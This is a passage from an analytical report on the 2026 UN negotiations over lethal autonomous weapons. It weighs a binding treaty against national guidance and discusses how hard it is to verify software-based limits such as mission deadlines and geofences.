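| III.7E: defined perimeter, military objects only | Limits on space and target type in the draft on 1 September |

The evidence for 1 September comes from a Human Rights Watch statement, and the evidence for the last hours comes from Türkiye's comments in a United Nations transcript. Neither gives the adopted wording. The chair later confirmed that the report specifies how people exercise control and human judgement and includes "relevant measures", so it is fairly likely that a version of III.7C stayed in the report. These accounts do not show what happened to B, D and E.

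Türkiye's statement also suggests that the design limits were still only recommendations. Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used the word "must", including the one on weapons reviews, where the wording in December had been "should". The list did not include paragraph 36, the successor to III.7, but Türkiye said the list was incomplete.

The loss of "design and development" matters because some limits can only be built in at that stage. A commander can shorten a search on the morning of an attack, but can't fit a self-destruct mechanism or a second sensor. The report may still influence designers indirectly, since a weapon that fails its legal review has to go back to them. The chair also said the report contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. But a manufacturer could now claim that the agreed text addresses only the people who use its product.

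Human Rights Watch says the final version covers only IHL, while earlier text referred to all international law. The chair described the final version as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which sounds broader because parts of human rights law also apply in wartime. The difference could matter to police and border forces that use similar weapons outside war.

### Two more years

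The September report was not binding, and it recommended only that the November review conference endorse its contents and decide how the group should continue. When the conference ended on 21 November, the parties had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some governments objected to a mandate to "negotiate" one, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

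A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. It could become a binding protocol to the convention, a political declaration or something in between. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of binding law was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

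Treaty supporters were in the majority, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By September the figure was 70. During the November conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a much higher number, but it measured support for a binding instrument rather than readiness to negotiate on a particular text, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts.

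Supporters could try another forum. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and no single state can veto such a vote. States frustrated with the convention negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside it. But the states with the most advanced weapons may stay away. Russia has said discussing the issue outside the convention would be counterproductive.

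Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accepted it. Amended Protocol II on mines has 22 fewer parties than its parent treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### The case for a treaty

The argument for a treaty starts from a gap in existing law. Everyone in the debate accepts that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but its rules do not specify how much human involvement an attack needs or how long a weapon may search. Two governments could examine the same six-hour mission in good faith and disagree about whether it is lawful. Austria warned the conference's preparatory committee that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

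The rules on mines are a good precedent for binding design limits. The law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when states negotiated Amended Protocol II, but a manufacturer could not tell from that prohibition how soon a mine had to destroy itself. The Protocol set specific limits of 30 and 120 days.

Autonomous weapons are much more varied than mines, so a single time limit would not suit them all. In the earlier calculation, the same tolerance for mistakes allowed six minutes over the plateau and ten hours in closed airspace. A treaty could instead require every mission to have a deadline and every state to record how it chose the deadline.

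Treaty supporters also expect competition to weaken national limits. The new American doctrine already cites adversaries' progress as a reason for greater autonomy, and those adversaries can cite American progress in the same way. If each side prefers to keep a limit but fears that the other will drop it, a treaty can help both keep it.

Competition between armies is a good reason to make some design limits binding law, but it is irrelevant to others. An army has its own reasons to want a geofence that protects its troops or software that avoids shooting down allied aircraft, as the Patriot accidents showed. Competition is a greater threat to limits that make an army forgo successful attacks and mainly protect people on the other side, such as the rule against firing when anyone is within 150 metres of the target.

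The treaty would also have to change what armies do, and the mine ban's record on this is mixed. The United States never joined the 1997 ban but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. This suggests that a ban can influence states outside it, though American forces may also have had little need for the mines. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. Governments can abandon a binding rule when they feel endangered, though it is harder to abandon than a directive.

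A weaker argument for binding law is that it would help keep these weapons from armed groups and criminals. The UN human rights office warned that weapons which target people could become increasingly accessible to such groups unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty could restrict manufacture and sales by states, but it would do little to stop a group from fitting a cheap drone with copied recognition software, because software is much easier to copy than a missile.

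### The case for national guidance

Opponents of a treaty agree that IHL already applies in full but conclude that nothing more is needed. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form.

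Russia's conclusion doesn't follow from its starting point alone, because a general rule can apply to a weapon and still leave its users unsure what they must do. Russia would also need to show that states can settle these details well enough by themselves. The dispute over whether one judgement can cover a six-hour search suggests that they haven't yet.

The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. During the September talks, it sought flexibility even in the non-binding text, including on human judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times. Guidance is attractive mainly because a government can revise it as the technology changes. NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive, whereas amending a treaty can take a decade.

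That is an advantage when engineers discover a new kind of failure. But a government can loosen its guidance as easily as tighten it, and other states may not find out. They can't currently tell whether the United States has updated its directive, and they can't read its targeting doctrine. A treaty could put technical details in an annex that experts revise regularly, which would address much of the concern about speed.

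Another premise is that autonomous weapons may spare civilians, as in the American argument about defending populated areas. Russia also claimed that they have big advantages in protecting civilians. This is a strong argument against banning all autonomous weapons, which neither the expert group nor the ICRC proposes. It is a much weaker argument against limits on time and area, since an accurate weapon can also have such limits.

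Türkiye objects to taking on obligations without its consent. It joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report created no new obligations, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also rejected any reading of the text that would require constant direct human control. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it is entitled to resist acquiring similar duties through a technical report. But its objection should not stop other states from negotiating a treaty, because the treaty would not bind Türkiye unless it joined.

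Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, which reproduces news agency copy, lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Israel also holds that people can exercise judgement through design, planning and activation, so it would find a treaty requirement for continuous supervision hard to accept. The United Kingdom and China were less definite at the preparatory committee, where both wanted further work within the convention by consensus and neither committed to a binding result.

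States can use treaties and guidance together. They already agree by treaty on rules such as distinction, and explain those rules to their forces in national manuals. A treaty could require autonomous weapons to have a time limit, a geographic boundary and a means of deactivation, while each state's directive explained how to test them. How much the treaty would add to the directives depends partly on whether its parties could tell if others were complying.

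### Limits that outsiders can't see

Limits set in software are harder to verify than physical ones. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a bomb, but may be unable to tell by looking which of two aircraft has software that stops its attacks at noon. The expert group's characterisation of autonomous weapons adds to the difficulty because, as the chair recorded in September, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A software update could therefore turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without changing anything an inspector can see.

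Suppose an army has 1,000 aircraft and has secretly removed the deadline from 50 of them. Inspectors examine 30 at random. The chance that they find at least one altered aircraft is about:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

That would be a fairly good deterrent against hidden changes to hardware. But if the army has an hour's warning and can reinstall the approved software in that time, the chance of detection is zero, even if the inspectors examine all 1,000. The army can remove the deadline again after the inspectors leave.

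A checksum helps only if the inspectors can trust whatever calculates it. If the aircraft's own computer reports the checksum, altered software can report the expected value. Inspectors could read the memory with their own equipment, but then they might learn which shapes and signals the weapon looks for. An enemy with that information could hide its launchers or build better decoys. Türkiye's refusal to share source code and training data therefore has a reasonable military basis as well as a commercial one.

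Inspectors with full access to the code would still not see the commander's choices. The same approved geofence software will enforce a boundary around an empty salt flat or a whole province, depending on which coordinates her staff load. Inspectors would also have to run their own tests on any learned component.

Records can provide part of the missing evidence. After each mission, an army could calculate a cryptographic checksum of the weapon's log and deposit it with an international body without revealing the log's contents. If someone later alleged an unlawful attack, the army would have to produce the log, and the body could check that it matched. This would expose any change made after the deposit, but it wouldn't show that the log was accurate or that the army had deposited a checksum for every mission. A munition that explodes on impact would also have to transmit its log beforehand,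 which jamming could prevent.

Opponents can argue that an unverifiable treaty would restrain only honest states, and they have a serious precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. If an army suspects that its enemy has removed the time limits from its aircraft, a treaty will do little to reduce the pressure to do the same.

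But outsiders can't verify compliance with a national directive either, so this objection weakens one advantage of a treaty without making guidance any better. IHL mostly operates without inspectors. A binding rule can still give a military lawyer grounds to reject a design, an officer grounds to refuse an order, and a court a standard to apply when evidence emerges years later.

The difficulty of verification is also a reason for a treaty to rely on physical limits rather than software. Inspectors can measure a fuel tank or a warhead and count the missiles an aircraft carries, and an army can't change these in an hour. For example, if the size of an aircraft's tank limited its flight to 30 minutes, other states could check this on an exported or captured aircraft, whereas they would have to trust an army that set the same limit in software.
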